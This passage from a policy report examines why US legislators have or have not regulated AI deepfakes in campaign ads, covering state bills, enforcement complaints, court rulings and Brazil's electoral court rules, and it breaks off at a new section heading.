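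Even this bill might not have stopped the best-known ads of 2026. The Republican committee's Talarico video carried a small AI label, and its makers could have argued that nobody was pretending to speak for his campaign. A prosecutor might reply that few viewers would notice the label. The bill's focus on fraud makes it easier to defend in court than a general ban, but probably less useful to a candidate whose opponents disclose their use of AI.

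The Federal Communications Commission, whose members also belong to parties, split over AI in political ads but not in robocalls. In February 2024, weeks after the fake Biden calls, it ruled unanimously that robocalls could not use AI-generated voices, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers push measure to limit impact of deceptive AI on elections* (2024). In May its Democratic chairwoman, Jessica Rosenworcel, proposed that radio and television ads about candidates or political issues disclose any AI-generated content. Bloomberg Law's *AI Use in Campaign Ads Would Have to Be Disclosed* (2024) reported that she stressed this was not a ban. In July the commission voted 3–2, along party lines, to ask for comments on the plan.

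The FCC had not adopted a final rule by January 2025, when Rosenworcel left and Brendan Carr, one of the two dissenters, became chairman. Carr had argued that the commission lacked the authority, and that voters would be confused if they saw a notice on a television ad but not on the same ad online. The Republican chairman of the Federal Election Commission had also complained that the plan intruded on his agency's jurisdiction, while a Democratic colleague supported it.

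The dispute over jurisdiction was real, since neither agency clearly had power over all AI political ads. But the officials who thought the FCC lacked authority were mostly the ones who disliked the rule. The robocall ruling was easier for everyone to accept because an old statute already restricted calls with an "artificial" voice, and most people who want to fake voices on the phone are scammers rather than campaigns.

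### How bills fail in the states

Most deepfake bills fail in state legislatures too. CAID's study estimates that roughly 8 percent become law, and about two dozen of the election bills on Public Citizen's list passed one chamber and then failed. There is seldom a record of who was responsible, but in several states the circumstances let us test a possible motive for blocking the bill.

Dade Phelan was the target of a false ad before he sponsored a disclosure bill, which the Texas Senate let die in 2025. Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, who presides over the Senate and released his own AI ad the next year, might have wanted to keep the technology available. But Patrick had also campaigned against Phelan in the 2024 primary, and their feud could explain the bill's failure even if Patrick had no opinion about deepfakes. The Senate also seems to have passed a deepfake bill, the companion to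 one by James Talarico. Public Citizen lists the companion as passing the House in March 2025, but this is probably a slip for the Senate, where the bill began. If so, each chamber approved a deepfake bill that the other did not, which looks more like rivalry between the chambers than a shared wish to do nothing.

Georgia's legislature twice came close to passing a law. The House passed a bill in February 2024, but the Senate shelved it the next month. Both chambers passed another bill, SB 9, in March 2025, but it failed in January 2026. The list records vetoes in other states but not in Georgia, so the chambers probably passed different versions and never agreed on one. Georgia therefore had no AI notice requirement when a super PAC ran its beauty-treatment ads against Jon Ossoff. The Republicans who control the legislature stood to gain from that gap in 2026. They are less likely to have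 been protecting such ads in March 2024, when almost nobody was making them.

Alaskan legislators passed an elections bill, SB 64, but removed its deepfake provision along the way. The state Senate passed the bill in May 2025 and the House passed it in 2026. Five other Alaskan bills on deepfakes have failed since 2024. Legislators may have disliked the provision, or they may have cared more about the rest of the bill. A politician who stands both to gain and to lose from deepfakes could easily put the rest of the bill first.

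Democratic legislatures have also let bills die. The Massachusetts House passed two in February 2026, but the state Senate, where Democrats have an overwhelming majority, passed neither. Curi and Deehan (2026) reported in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* that voters there would go into the midterms with no protection as a result. Connecticut's bills failed in 2024, 2025 and 2026. If keeping AI ads legal mainly helped Republicans, Democrats in these states had no partisan reason to let the bills fail.

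Governors have also stopped bills. Republican governors Jeff Landry of Louisiana and Glenn Youngkin of Virginia each vetoed two, Landry in June 2024 and Youngkin in March 2025. Louisiana enacted a law in June 2026, while Landry was still in office. It requires warnings on certain ads that falsely depict candidates and on campaign calls that use artificial versions of public figures' voices, according to the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026). The law's timing fits poorly with the theory of party advantage, because Republican groups were then buying most of the country's AI ads.

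Utah already requires labels and may go further. In August 2026 Heidi Balderree, a Republican state senator, circulated *Prohibiting AI Election Interference*, a plan to ban realistic deepfakes made without the depicted person's consent to hurt a candidate or sway an election. The ban would apply for 45 days before a party's nominating convention, a primary or an election, and would carry the same penalty as other campaign-spending violations (Balderree, 2026). She is proposing this stricter rule in a state that her own party dominates. Legislators hope to act in the 2027 session, according to *It's too late for the midterms, but Utah lawmakers want AI out* (Rikard-Bell, 2026).

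The Spokesman-Review's *AI-generated content is flooding political campaigns* (2026) describes a July 2026 attack ad that showed California governor Gavin Newsom operating a robotic Democratic Party machine that picks Xavier Becerra as his successor. California enacted another election deepfake bill, AB 502, that September. The ad did not inspire the bill, which had passed the lower house in April 2025, more than a year earlier. At most, the ad might have helped the bill through its last stages.

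### What Congress did pass

Congress showed that it can restrict AI content when it passed the Take It Down Act in 2025. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. The Senate passed it unanimously, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it in May. Its lead sponsors were Cruz and Klobuchar. A year earlier, Cruz had voted by proxy against both of Klobuchar's campaign-ad bills. He was willing to work with her on AI and to make platforms take content down, so a general reluctance to regulate AI can't explain why he opposed regulating campaign ads.

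Several reasons other than self-interest could explain why Congress has acted on intimate deepfakes but not on political ones. The victims of intimate deepfakes include many teenagers, whom politicians want to help. Political speech also has stronger legal protection, and campaigns have little use for intimate images, so the comparison can't show whether lawmakers sincerely care about free speech or want to keep a campaign tool.

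The NO FAKES Act, a bill about faces and voices in general, comes closer to separating the two. It would give everyone, presumably including politicians, a property right in their own voice and likeness, and would require platforms to remove unauthorised deepfakes. It has eight Republican and seven Democratic co-sponsors, and the Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by voice vote in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Republican groups were well ahead in AI ads by then. If Republican senators were determined to protect their party's use of opponents' faces, we might expect them to have fought this bill harder.

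They may have felt no need to, because the bill exempts parody and many campaigns would call their deepfakes parody. Cruz and two other Republicans raised concerns at the meeting, as did Alex Padilla, a California Democrat. Mike Lee of Utah worried that the bill could "inadvertently chill free speech", much the same complaint Fischer had made about campaign ads. Some Republican senators therefore make this argument even when no campaign ads are involved, which makes it more credible.

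Ordinary gridlock also stops bills that few people oppose. The Kids Online Safety Act had 73 co-sponsors in the Senate in June 2026, but neither a committee nor the full chamber had taken it up. A committee approved Klobuchar's bill on guidelines for election officials 11–0, but four months later *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Elections* (Hooshidary and Kuckuk, 2024) still listed it among bills that members had only introduced. Her other two bills had bipartisan support, but less than these.

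### Leaving it to the states

Fischer objected that Klobuchar's bills would pre-empt, or override, state law. She wanted to leave election deepfakes to the states, but this works poorly for federal races. The Texas ban exempts candidates for federal office, and the Federal Election Campaign Act already overrides some state rules about federal campaigns, though how far it overrides deepfake laws is unsettled. A Senate candidate could therefore be protected by neither federal nor state deepfake law.

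Some Republicans in Congress have also tried to limit what states can do about AI. In May 2025 a House committee took up a budget proposal that would have blocked state AI regulation, including election deepfake laws, for ten years, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Because the federal government had not acted, this would have left most AI campaign ads with no specific rules. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the provision. Fischer voted with the majority, which was consistent with her defence of state authority but carried little political risk because nearly every senator did the same.

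Pre-emption returned in other forms. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated with the White House over a package that would override some state AI laws and include the NO FAKES Act, Roll Call reported. Her office described its purpose as protecting "kids, creators, and communities" and did not mention elections. These efforts have much broader aims than regulating campaign ads, and AI companies that don't want to follow 50 sets of rules are an obvious source of support, so the efforts are weak evidence that politicians want to protect their own deepfakes. But a state legislature might reasonably hesitate to spend time on a law that the federal government could soon override.

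### Did party advantage matter?

Republicans dominated AI advertising in 2026, and Republicans in Congress have been the main obstacle to regulating it. But the timing makes it doubtful that they opposed regulation because their party benefited from the ads. Every Republican on the Rules Committee withheld support from Klobuchar's ad bills in May 2024, when hardly anyone was buying AI ads and nobody could be sure which party would use them more. The two parties' general positions have stayed the same since then even though the stakes have changed enormously, as we would expect if ideology mattered more than advantage.

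Democrats have faced the opposite accusation. WSJ Free Expression's *Democrats vs. the AI Ad Machine*, an opinion article, pointed out that Schiff and Khanna come from a state where AI ads had boosted two unlikely Republican challengers. But Right Now Oregon's *Chavez-DeRemer, Colleagues Introduce Landmark Bipartisan Bill to Combat Fraudulent AI Campaign Ads* (2024) shows that Schiff first introduced the bill in September 2024, with one Democratic and two Republican co-sponsors. That was before those campaigns, so the ads didn't give him the idea, though they may have made him more eager to reintroduce the bill.

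Party advantage could better explain why the Republican co-sponsors have disappeared. Schiff's 2026 announcement named no Republicans. Of the two Republican co-sponsors from 2024, Lori Chavez-DeRemer had lost her seat, so her absence is not evidence of lost support, but Brian Fitzpatrick of Pennsylvania was still in the House. Hawley and Collins renewed their support for Klobuchar's ban in March 2025, before the boom in AI ads, and have not had to vote on it since. A roll call now would show whether they still support a ban that would hurt their party much more than it would have in 2024.

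A subtler form of self-interest might help explain why Republican states passed laws. In a state that one party dominates, a politician's most dangerous rival is often in the same party and equally able to make deepfakes. This is close to the two-party example in which the sides are evenly matched and both gain from a ban. Phelan's trouble came in a Republican primary, and Balderree's plan would cover nominating conventions. In the contest for a majority in Congress, by contrast, each party's national committees and super PACs compete against the other party's, and one side has a clear lead in AI ads.

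The problem with this explanation is that most House members also hold safe seats and have more to fear from a primary than from a general election. In Kentucky's 4th district in 2026, one AI ad showed the Republican congressman Thomas Massie holding hands with Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ilhan Omar and checking into a hotel with them. Another showed his Republican challenger, Ed Gallrein, deserting Trump in a foxhole. Members who watched that race had a selfish reason to want a federal rule, regardless of any advantage their party had nationally. Even so, none of the 2026 bills has a Republican sponsor yet.

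## Do the laws restrain politicians, and which have survived in court?

There is little sign that state laws on AI campaign content have changed what campaigns publish. The broadest evidence comes from *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026), a University of Washington study of 12,977 candidates who ran for Congress, state legislatures, governor, state attorney general or mayor between 2023 and 2025. The researchers collected text and images from campaign websites, posts on X and an archive of campaign emails.

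### How much AI content campaigns publish

To check the text, the researchers used Pangram, a commercial AI detector that labels each sample as human, AI or mixed. They counted mixed samples as AI content. Independent tests have found that Pangram rarely flags human writing as AI, but it works best on passages of more than 100 words, and many posts on X are shorter.

For images, they used GPT-5.4-mini, a small general-purpose OpenAI model. They first tested it on 340 images that other researchers had labelled, half of them AI-generated. Its answers matched 78.3 percent of the labels. It missed about a third of the AI images and wrongly flagged about a tenth of the others as AI-generated.

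Pangram flagged 7.6 percent of about 30,000 text samples, and the image model flagged 6.1 percent of about 105,000 images. The image figure is less reliable. In the trial, the model wrongly flagged a tenth of real photos. At that rate, it would have flagged about 10 percent of the campaign images even if none were made with AI, so its error rate on them must have been lower. Still, an unknown share of the 6.1 percent is probably real photographs. AI content rose significantly between 2024 and 2025 in races for the US House and for both chambers of state legislatures. This increase is easier to trust, because a steady error rate would not produce one.

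Hardly any of this content carried a notice that AI was used. The researchers searched the website text for phrases disclosing AI use and found only one notice, which read "this website contains content created with artificial intelligence". They also found no notice from the candidate or the platform on 505 randomly chosen X posts with flagged images, though the detector makes mistakes and some of those images may not have needed one.

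Leaving AI content unlabeled does not by itself break the law. Most disclosure laws cover only "materially deceptive" content, which roughly means a realistic fake that misleads people about what someone said or did. In most states, a candidate who uses AI to draft a page on school funding does not have to label it. Wisconsin's law is an exception because it is not explicitly about deception. Many laws also apply only shortly before an election, while the researchers collected posts from five months before the vote to a month after it. They did not judge whether any item was deceptive, so their figures don't show how many candidates broke the law.

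Spending reports would not help a regulator much either. The researchers found 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools, but only four had paid for tools that generate images or graphics. The detectors found no AI content from about half of the 129. A campaign that uses a free tool, or hires a designer who uses one, has no AI expense to report.

### Whether candidates use less AI under a law

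Gueorguieva and colleagues gave each campaign a score from 0 (no AI content) to 1 (all AI content). Incumbents scored roughly 0.056, about 20 percent lower than challengers, who scored roughly 0.07. A strict law would therefore restrict incumbents less, which fits the prediction that they would write laws to shield themselves. But the gap is tiny in absolute terms and mostly concerns routine content that the laws don't cover. Republicans scored about 5 percent higher than Democrats, a far smaller gap than in paid AI ads in 2026.

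The researchers compared candidates in states with and without a law in two ways. In the simpler comparison, candidates scored about 6 percent higher in states with disclosure laws, and about 15 percent higher in states with prohibitions, than in states with no law. This is probably because legislatures acted where campaigns were already using more AI, or because the states differ in some other way, rather than because the laws encouraged AI use.

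The second comparison addresses that problem by looking at candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, and comparing the change with the change elsewhere over the same years. It also adjusts for incumbency, party, funding and the partisan lean of the district. The researchers found no overall association. The estimated difference was −0.018 on a transformed version of the score, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.059 to 0.023, so the true difference could easily be zero.

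Federal candidates were the exception, using modestly less AI content under a state law (estimate −0.035, interval −0.064 to −0.005). The estimate for state candidates was −0.026, but the interval included zero. The sample of 144 municipal candidates was too small to show much.

The laws are an unlikely explanation for the federal result. State laws have the least power over federal candidates, and the Texas ban exempts them altogether. The estimate for state candidates is also not much smaller, so the difference between the two groups may be noise. Even if the laws had no effect on anyone, three independent tests would have about a one-in-seven chance of producing at least one statistically significant result. Gueorguieva and colleagues caution that the differences are not evidence that the laws changed candidates' behaviour.

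The study also left out video, which is a more serious limitation. The fakes that worried legislators were mostly video and audio, and the boom in AI video ads came after the study's data ended. A deepfake law might have stopped a consultant from faking a rival's confession without affecting the number of AI-written web pages. Researchers could test this by comparing video ads in state races with and without a law, adjusting for how competitive each race was.

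### Complaints and warning letters

Known enforcement has consisted mostly of complaints and lawyers' letters. No fine or criminal conviction under a state deepfake law is known, though a small local case could easily have been missed. The case over the fake Biden calls began before New Hampshire had a deepfake law.

| State | Who complained in 2026 | Against whom | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
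| Texas | Vikki Goodwin, Democratic candidate for lieutenant governor | Dan Patrick, Republican lieutenant governor | His campaign removed the ads |
| New York | The state Democratic chair | Bruce Blakeman, Republican candidate for governor | None |
| Wisconsin | A resident of Eau Claire | Derrick Van Orden, Republican congressman | None |
| Maryland | Five complaints, including one from Governor Wes Moore's lawyers | Various | One violation, over a wrong election date |
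| Colorado | Cathy Kipp, Democratic state senator | Independence Institute, a conservative think tank | Dismissed as satire |

Most of the people who complained were politicians or their allies, and most of their targets were Republicans or conservatives. We would expect this because Republicans and their allies pay for most of the AI ads, so it doesn't show that enforcers are biased against them.

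In Texas, Goodwin filed a criminal complaint over the ad with the brisket tax. *AI campaign deepfakes are starting to draw legal threats* (Walker, 2026) reports her argument that the ban's 30-day period should count back from the start of early voting, not from election day. Early voting in Texas starts about two weeks before election day, so even on her reading the ban would have begun in mid-September, after Patrick released the ad. His spokesperson called it "obvious parody". The campaign took the ads down, perhaps because of the complaint or because they had run their course.

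Van Orden was less cooperative. In August he had posted a video in which a fake version of his Democratic opponent, Rebecca Cooke, says she wants to "take advantage of as much corruption as possible". When her lawyers demanded in a letter that he stop, he replied with an AI video of a duck in a Democratic Socialists of America T-shirt, yelling "cease and desist". Focal News' *Wisconsin ethics panel receives complaint over AI image* (2026) describes the resident's complaint, which followed in October. A candidate in North Carolina sent a similar letter to a Republican state senator, although that state has no law on AI in campaign ads. Anyone can send such a letter, but the recipient can easily ignore it if no law supports the demand.

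The only confirmed violation in this record was an ad that gave Maryland voters the wrong election date, which the state's board of elections found. It did not concern a politician's reputation. According to WCBM's *Maryland election officials report few AI deepfakes, but law has limits* (2026), the board can act only on false information about voting procedures, results or voting rights. It forwards other complaints to the state prosecutor, whose office does not discuss its investigations. Moore's lawyers had complained about an ad that used his likeness to suggest he opposed a ballot measure on redistricting, and the board did not answer questions about what happened to that complaint. There may therefore be more enforcement in Maryland than the public can see.

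The Colorado case went furthest. In June 2026 the Independence Institute posted a video in which an AI version of Senator Kipp, working as a supermarket cashier, refuses to hand over a customer's change because the money should go to education. Kipp had co-sponsored a measure letting the state keep surplus revenue it would otherwise refund to taxpayers. She complained in August, and the state's Elections Division took up the case in September, arguing that the video lacked the clear notice Colorado law requires. *Colorado Hearing Officer Tosses Deepfake Complaint Against Independence Institute* (Focal News, 2026) reported that the hearing officer, Macon Cowles, agreed that the notice was too small and appeared for only about three seconds, but dismissed the complaint because the law exempts satire. Two other complaints were still waiting for review.

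This is close to what Issacharoff and Pildes would have feared. A sitting legislator used a deepfake law against critics of her own policy, and a state agency took her side. The satire exemption then worked as intended, but only after three months and with a lawyer's help. Someone with less money might have deleted the video. Kipp didn't get quick relief either, since the decision came after voters had approved her measure.

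### Why there are so few penalties

Most of the laws are new, and 2026 was the first year campaigns ran AI ads on a large scale. Prosecutors may still be working on cases from the autumn. If no penalties have followed by the end of 2027, timing will be a less plausible explanation.

The narrow wording of the laws probably explains more. The best-known fakes of 2026 concerned federal candidates, appeared too early, carried a label, or left room for a satire defence, and enforcers cannot punish legal ads. The narrow wording is consistent with the prediction of weak rules, but also with First Amendment law.

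The record could also be empty because the laws deter campaigns from breaking them. The Washington study offers little evidence of this, although it did not cover video. Van Orden's duck does not suggest much fear of the law either. Candace Turitto of the University of Maryland told the Baltimore Sun, in a report carried by WCBM, that a campaign might decide a misleading ad was worth a $5,000 fine, especially if legal action came only after the election. Maryland's law also allows up to five years in prison, which would be a greater deterrent if campaigns expected anyone to be imprisoned.

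Officials may also be unwilling to pursue powerful politicians, and Patrick is one of the most powerful in Texas. But there are too few cases to tell whether officials hold back out of reluctance or because the case is weak. Testing whether they penalise their own side at the same rate as the other, as proposed earlier, will require many more decisions.

### The California rulings

Courts have done more than prosecutors to determine what the laws mean in practice. The most important case began on 26 July 2024, when the satirist Christopher Kohls posted a video, labelled as parody, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice calls her "the ultimate diversity hire". Harris was then running for president. Governor Gavin Newsom of California, a fellow Democrat, responded on X that manipulating a voice in this way "should be illegal" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake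 Law Struck by Judge*). On 17 September he signed two laws on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued the same day.

One of the laws, AB 2839, banned people from knowingly distributing certain deceptive election content with malice, according to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), the legislature coordinated with Newsom's office to remove the bill's exemption for satire and require a label instead. The institute represents Kohls, so it is not neutral. If its account is right, this is the clearest known example of an officeholder shaping a deepfake law to restrict ridicule. Newsom may also have believed that viewers would mistake the voice for Harris's.

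John Mendez, a federal judge in the Eastern District of California, blocked AB 2839 provisionally in October 2024 (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2024) and permanently in August 2025 (*Kohls v. Bonta*, 2025). The 2025 ruling is the fullest judicial analysis of such a law so far.

Mendez first found that the law restricted speech because of its content, in three ways. It covered particular topics, such as candidates and voting machines. It discriminated by viewpoint, because it punished fakes likely to harm a candidate but not fakes likely to help one. It also treated speakers differently, because candidates could post deepfakes of themselves if they added a label, while he wrote that others, including the satirists who were suing, were "categorically barred". That overstates the difference a little, since the law also let other people post labelled deepfakes if they were satire, a condition that did not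 apply to candidates' deepfakes of themselves.

Mendez then considered whether the banned speech belonged to a category that the First Amendment doesn't protect, such as defamation or fraud. Defamation requires actual harm, and fraud requires that someone relied on the falsehood and was harmed as a result. AB 2839 required only that a fake be "reasonably likely" to cause harm. It also let any recipient of the content sue, while defamation law allows only the person harmed to sue. He worried that this would allow almost anybody "to act as a censorship czar".

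Since no exception applied, the law had to pass strict scrutiny. Mendez accepted that California had a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes, and cited the fake Biden calls as an example of the danger. But the law failed the test's second requirement, that the state use the least restrictive means available. California could have relied on existing laws against defamation and invasions of privacy, banned only provable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote, or allowed only candidates who had suffered harm to sue. It could also have paid for public education or left corrections to fact-checkers and crowdsourced notes on social media. California's expert argued that deepfakes spread too fast for corrections to catch up, but Mendez did not think the state had proved it. He also found the law too vague.

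Mendez's reasoning complicates the argument that politicians wrote these laws to protect themselves. Many state laws let candidates sue but not voters, which seems to support that argument, but Mendez suggested this limit as a way to make a law more constitutional. A legislature that cared only about voters might still let only candidates sue, on its lawyers' advice. His point about viewpoint, however, supports the self-interest argument. To avoid favouring flattering fakes over hostile ones, a legislature would have to cover both, and politicians would lose a use of AI that most laws now leave them.

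The other California law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to block certain deceptive content about candidates. Its challengers included X and the video platform Rumble. According to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, Mendez struck it down in August 2025 under Section 230, a federal statute that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Because the ruling rested on a conflict between state and federal law, it doesn't settle whether the First Amendment would allow such a requirement. California has appealed, and by March 2026 both sides had filed briefs with the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

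### Hawaii and Montana

Hawaii's Act 191 banned people from recklessly distributing deceptive media in political advertisements, from February of each election year until the general election, unless the media carried a prominent disclaimer. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website that had also sued in California, challenged the law, and Judge Shanlyn Park struck it down on 30 January 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026) quotes the ruling at length.

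Park reasoned much as Mendez had. The law punished even a risk of harm, so it went beyond defamation and fraud and had to pass strict scrutiny. Hawaii did not deny that it could use measures that restrict no speech, and argued only that they would be less effective. But the state's own expert agreed that teaching people to recognise deepfakes would help, and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. Park answered that a state may not sacrifice speech to save effort.

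Park also found the law vague, partly because of who would apply it. An enforcement agency would have to estimate whether an ad risked harming a candidate or changing votes, and its officials could let their own views decide. Her objection is a legal version of the concern in the two-party example, where an enforcer allied with one side left the other worse off than it would have been with no law. One alternative the Babylon Bee's lawyers suggested, a government database that flags deceptive content, has a similar weakness because its officials would have to decide which attacks on politicians to call false. They could do less damage, though, because a flag doesn't carry a jail sentence.

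Hawaii chose not to appeal, according to *The Babylon Bee Victorious in Lawsuit Challenging Anti-Free Speech Law in Hawaii*, published by Alliance Defending Freedom, the legal group that represented the website.

The Montana case involved Dan Bartel, a former Republican state legislator who coordinates advertising for a political committee that planned to run AI-generated ads in legislative races. In September 2026 Judge Susan Watters barred the state from enforcing its law, which requires disclaimers on negative AI ads, against him and the committee. She found that they had good reason to fear enforcement because of complaints during the primaries and the response of Montana's commissioner of political practices (Lutey, 2026, *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*). The decision is not final (MediaPost, 2026, *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules*). The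 order protects only those who sued, so Montana can in principle still enforce the law against everyone else.

Montana's law was relatively mild. Sponsors could comply by adding a disclaimer, and the planned fine for a first violation was small. If Watters' view prevails, requiring labels instead of a ban and keeping penalties low won't be enough to protect a deepfake law in court.

### Why Minnesota's ban is still in force

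Minnesota's law, like California's AB 2839, bans some deepfakes even when they carry a label. It has survived two challenges, but neither court decided whether it violates the First Amendment.

Kohls and Mary Franson, a Republican member of the Minnesota House, brought the first challenge in September 2024. Franson asked the court to block the ban before the case was decided, and it refused. In February 2026 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld that refusal because she had waited 16 months after the law passed, which undercut her claim that the matter was urgent. The ban can stay in force while the case continues, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026).

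X brought the second challenge. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reported that in December 2025 Judge Laura Provinzino rejected X's argument that Section 230 overrides the ban, but did not address its free-speech claim. She also found that X had not shown the law was likely to harm it, which a party must do before a court will hear its case.

| Law | Main challengers | Ruling | Position in 2026 |
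|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 | Kohls, Babylon Bee | Violates the First Amendment; too vague | Permanently blocked |
| California AB 2655 | X, Rumble, Babylon Bee, Kohls | Conflicts with Section 230 | Blocked; briefs filed on appeal by March |
| Hawaii Act 191 | Babylon Bee | Violates the First Amendment; too vague | Permanently blocked; no appeal |
| Montana's disclosure law | Bartel and a political committee | Probably violates the First Amendment | Blocked for those who sued |
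| Minnesota's ban | Kohls and Franson; X | No decision on free speech | In force |

All the laws that lost were in states covered by the Ninth Circuit, and all lost in trial courts, whose decisions don't bind judges elsewhere. In August 2026, before the Montana ruling, Axios counted 29 states with laws in effect. No court has ruled on most of those laws. Many of them define harm in terms of a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, as the California and Hawaii laws did, so they would probably be vulnerable before a judge who followed Mendez or Park.

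### What courts can't do about missing laws

Judges have struck down laws that protect politicians from critics, but they can't help when politicians decline to pass a law at all. A Georgia voter who wanted AI labels on the ads about Jon Ossoff had nobody to sue, because the First Amendment limits what legislatures may forbid but doesn't give voters a right to such labels.

A court has the same difficulty when it finds that legislators favoured themselves. Judge Mendez objected that AB 2839 was more lenient towards candidates who posted deepfakes of themselves. A legislature could make the rule equally strict for candidates, but he could only block the law. His ruling also freed candidates from the labelling rule, so they ended up with more freedom to use deepfakes than the exemption had given them.

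When a court strikes down a law, only the legislature can decide what replaces it. Axios reported that Hawaii responded in July 2026 by banning deepfakes in any advertising without the subject's consent, and that California now requires disclosures on AI-generated images in general. Because these rules also apply outside politics, legislators would find it harder to tailor them to their own campaigns, the advantage Vermeule saw in general rules. California has also enacted another election deepfake law, AB 502, so it has not given up on regulating campaigns directly.

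A politician who likes using deepfakes could vote for a sweeping ban, take credit for it and wait for a judge to block it. There is no evidence that anyone has done this, but it would carry little risk.

If courts keep blocking the broadest laws, the remaining laws will have narrow definitions and generous exemptions, much as they would if politicians had written them to protect their own use of AI. Researchers studying what legislators intended should therefore include the laws that courts have blocked.

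## Are the rules different where courts or election commissions write them?

American judges can strike down a deepfake law but cannot write one. In Brazil, judges write the rules, and in Indonesia a court added one by reinterpreting the election law. India leaves the matter to an election commission. The rule-makers in these three countries do not run for office. South Korea's legislators do, and like American legislators they regulate their own campaigns, so South Korea is a test of whether politicians can be strict with themselves.

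| Country | Rule-maker | How members get their seats | Main rule | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Superior Electoral Court, seven judges | Three come from the Supreme Court and two from the Superior Court of Justice; the president picks two lawyers from the Supreme Court's lists | Nobody may use a deepfake to help or harm a candidacy | Loss of office and a ban on running again |
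| Indonesia | Constitutional Court, nine judges | The president, the legislature and the Supreme Court choose three each | Candidates may not campaign with photos that AI has altered excessively | None named |
| India | Election Commission, three members | The president appoints them on the advice of a panel with a government majority | Parties and candidates should label AI content and remove deepfakes | None of its own |
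| South Korea | National Assembly | Voters elect them | Nobody may campaign with realistic AI fakes in the last 90 days | Seven years in prison |

### Brazil's ban

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) runs elections, judges disputes about them and issues binding resolutions on campaigning. In February 2024, when Brazil's Congress had passed no general law on AI, the TSE banned campaign deepfakes. The ban covers a fake image or voice of anyone "living, deceased or fictitious", according to a summary by the federal prosecutors' office (MPF). It applies even if the person depicted agrees (Correio Braziliense, 2026), so it also stops politicians from using flattering deepfakes of themselves, which Minnesota's consent clause allows.

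Campaigns may still use other AI content if they label it and name the technology, but the boundary between permitted and banned content is unclear. The election lawyers Coura, de Liz and Gomes argue in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that the rules treat similar content inconsistently, because generative AI can now produce from scratch what once required altering a real video.

TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) tightened the court's rules for the 2026 general election. From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may publish new AI content that uses the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, even with a label. Platforms share liability if they fail to remove unlabelled or banned content immediately. Chatbots may not recommend a candidate, even if a user asks. If a complainant would struggle to prove that a video is fake, the judge may require the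 person responsible for the video to prove that it is lawful. American candidates, by contrast, often have to prove the maker's intent.

The Brazilian court assigned the drafting on 15 December 2025, held a public hearing in February, received 326 suggestions and unanimously approved the text on 2 March, eleven weeks after assigning it. Members of the US Congress have been introducing bills on the subject since 2023. The court's independence from elections only partly explains the difference. Brazilian law also sets a deadline of 5 March in each election year, and the court's seven judges can always decide by majority, whereas the US Federal Election Commission can deadlock along party lines.

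The resolution requires platforms to give candidates, parties and coalitions a special channel for reporting violations, but it does not mention voters. Many American states give candidates a special right to sue, which is often taken as evidence of lawmakers' self-interest. That evidence is weaker if judges who never run for office also put candidates first.

### The Bolsonaro avatar

The best-known test of the ban came in July 2026, when the Liberal Party held a convention to nominate Senator Flávio Bolsonaro to run against President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. The convention included a video in which an AI version of Flávio's father, former president Jair Bolsonaro, endorsed him. Jair Bolsonaro had received a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt, and a court order barred him from publishing political messages. His lawyers said he had not authorised the video (Souza, 2026, *Uso de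 IA na disputa divide STF e TSE*). Flávio's lawyers called the avatar a "technological doll" with clear watermarks and compared it to the paper masks that campaigns have always used.

Lula's Workers' Party and two allied parties asked the TSE to punish Flávio. The court refused on 1 September by 4 votes to 3. In the leading opinion, the court's president, Kassio Nunes Marques, reasoned that the convention was a closed event, although the party streamed it on YouTube, and that an endorsement addressed to party members is not necessarily advertising to voters (Abrão, 2026, *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro*).

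The court also narrowed the ban for everyone. According to Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026), a fake now counts as a deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a real recording, and the ban applies only to electoral advertising. Meio News reports a 5–2 vote on limiting the ban to advertising, while AP (2026) reports that the 5–2 vote was on the definition. A party can now show its members a flattering fake at a convention and stream it nationwide.

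Six of the seven judges had joined the unanimous vote for the new rules in March, before the avatar existed. In September, when they knew whom the rule would hurt, those six split three to three, as we would expect from Vermeule's warning about interpretation.

The judges split partly according to which politician had chosen them. Jair Bolsonaro had nominated Nunes Marques and André Mendonça to the Supreme Court, and both voted against punishing his son. Lula had appointed two of the three dissenters, Floriano de Azevedo Marques and Estela Aranha, to the TSE. But the seventh judge, Dias Toffoli, whom Lula had nominated to the Supreme Court in 2009, voted with Bolsonaro's nominees and gave them their majority. A conservative president may also choose judges who dislike restrictions on speech, so one vote can't show whether the judges acted from ideology or interest.

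### Fast removals and slow punishments

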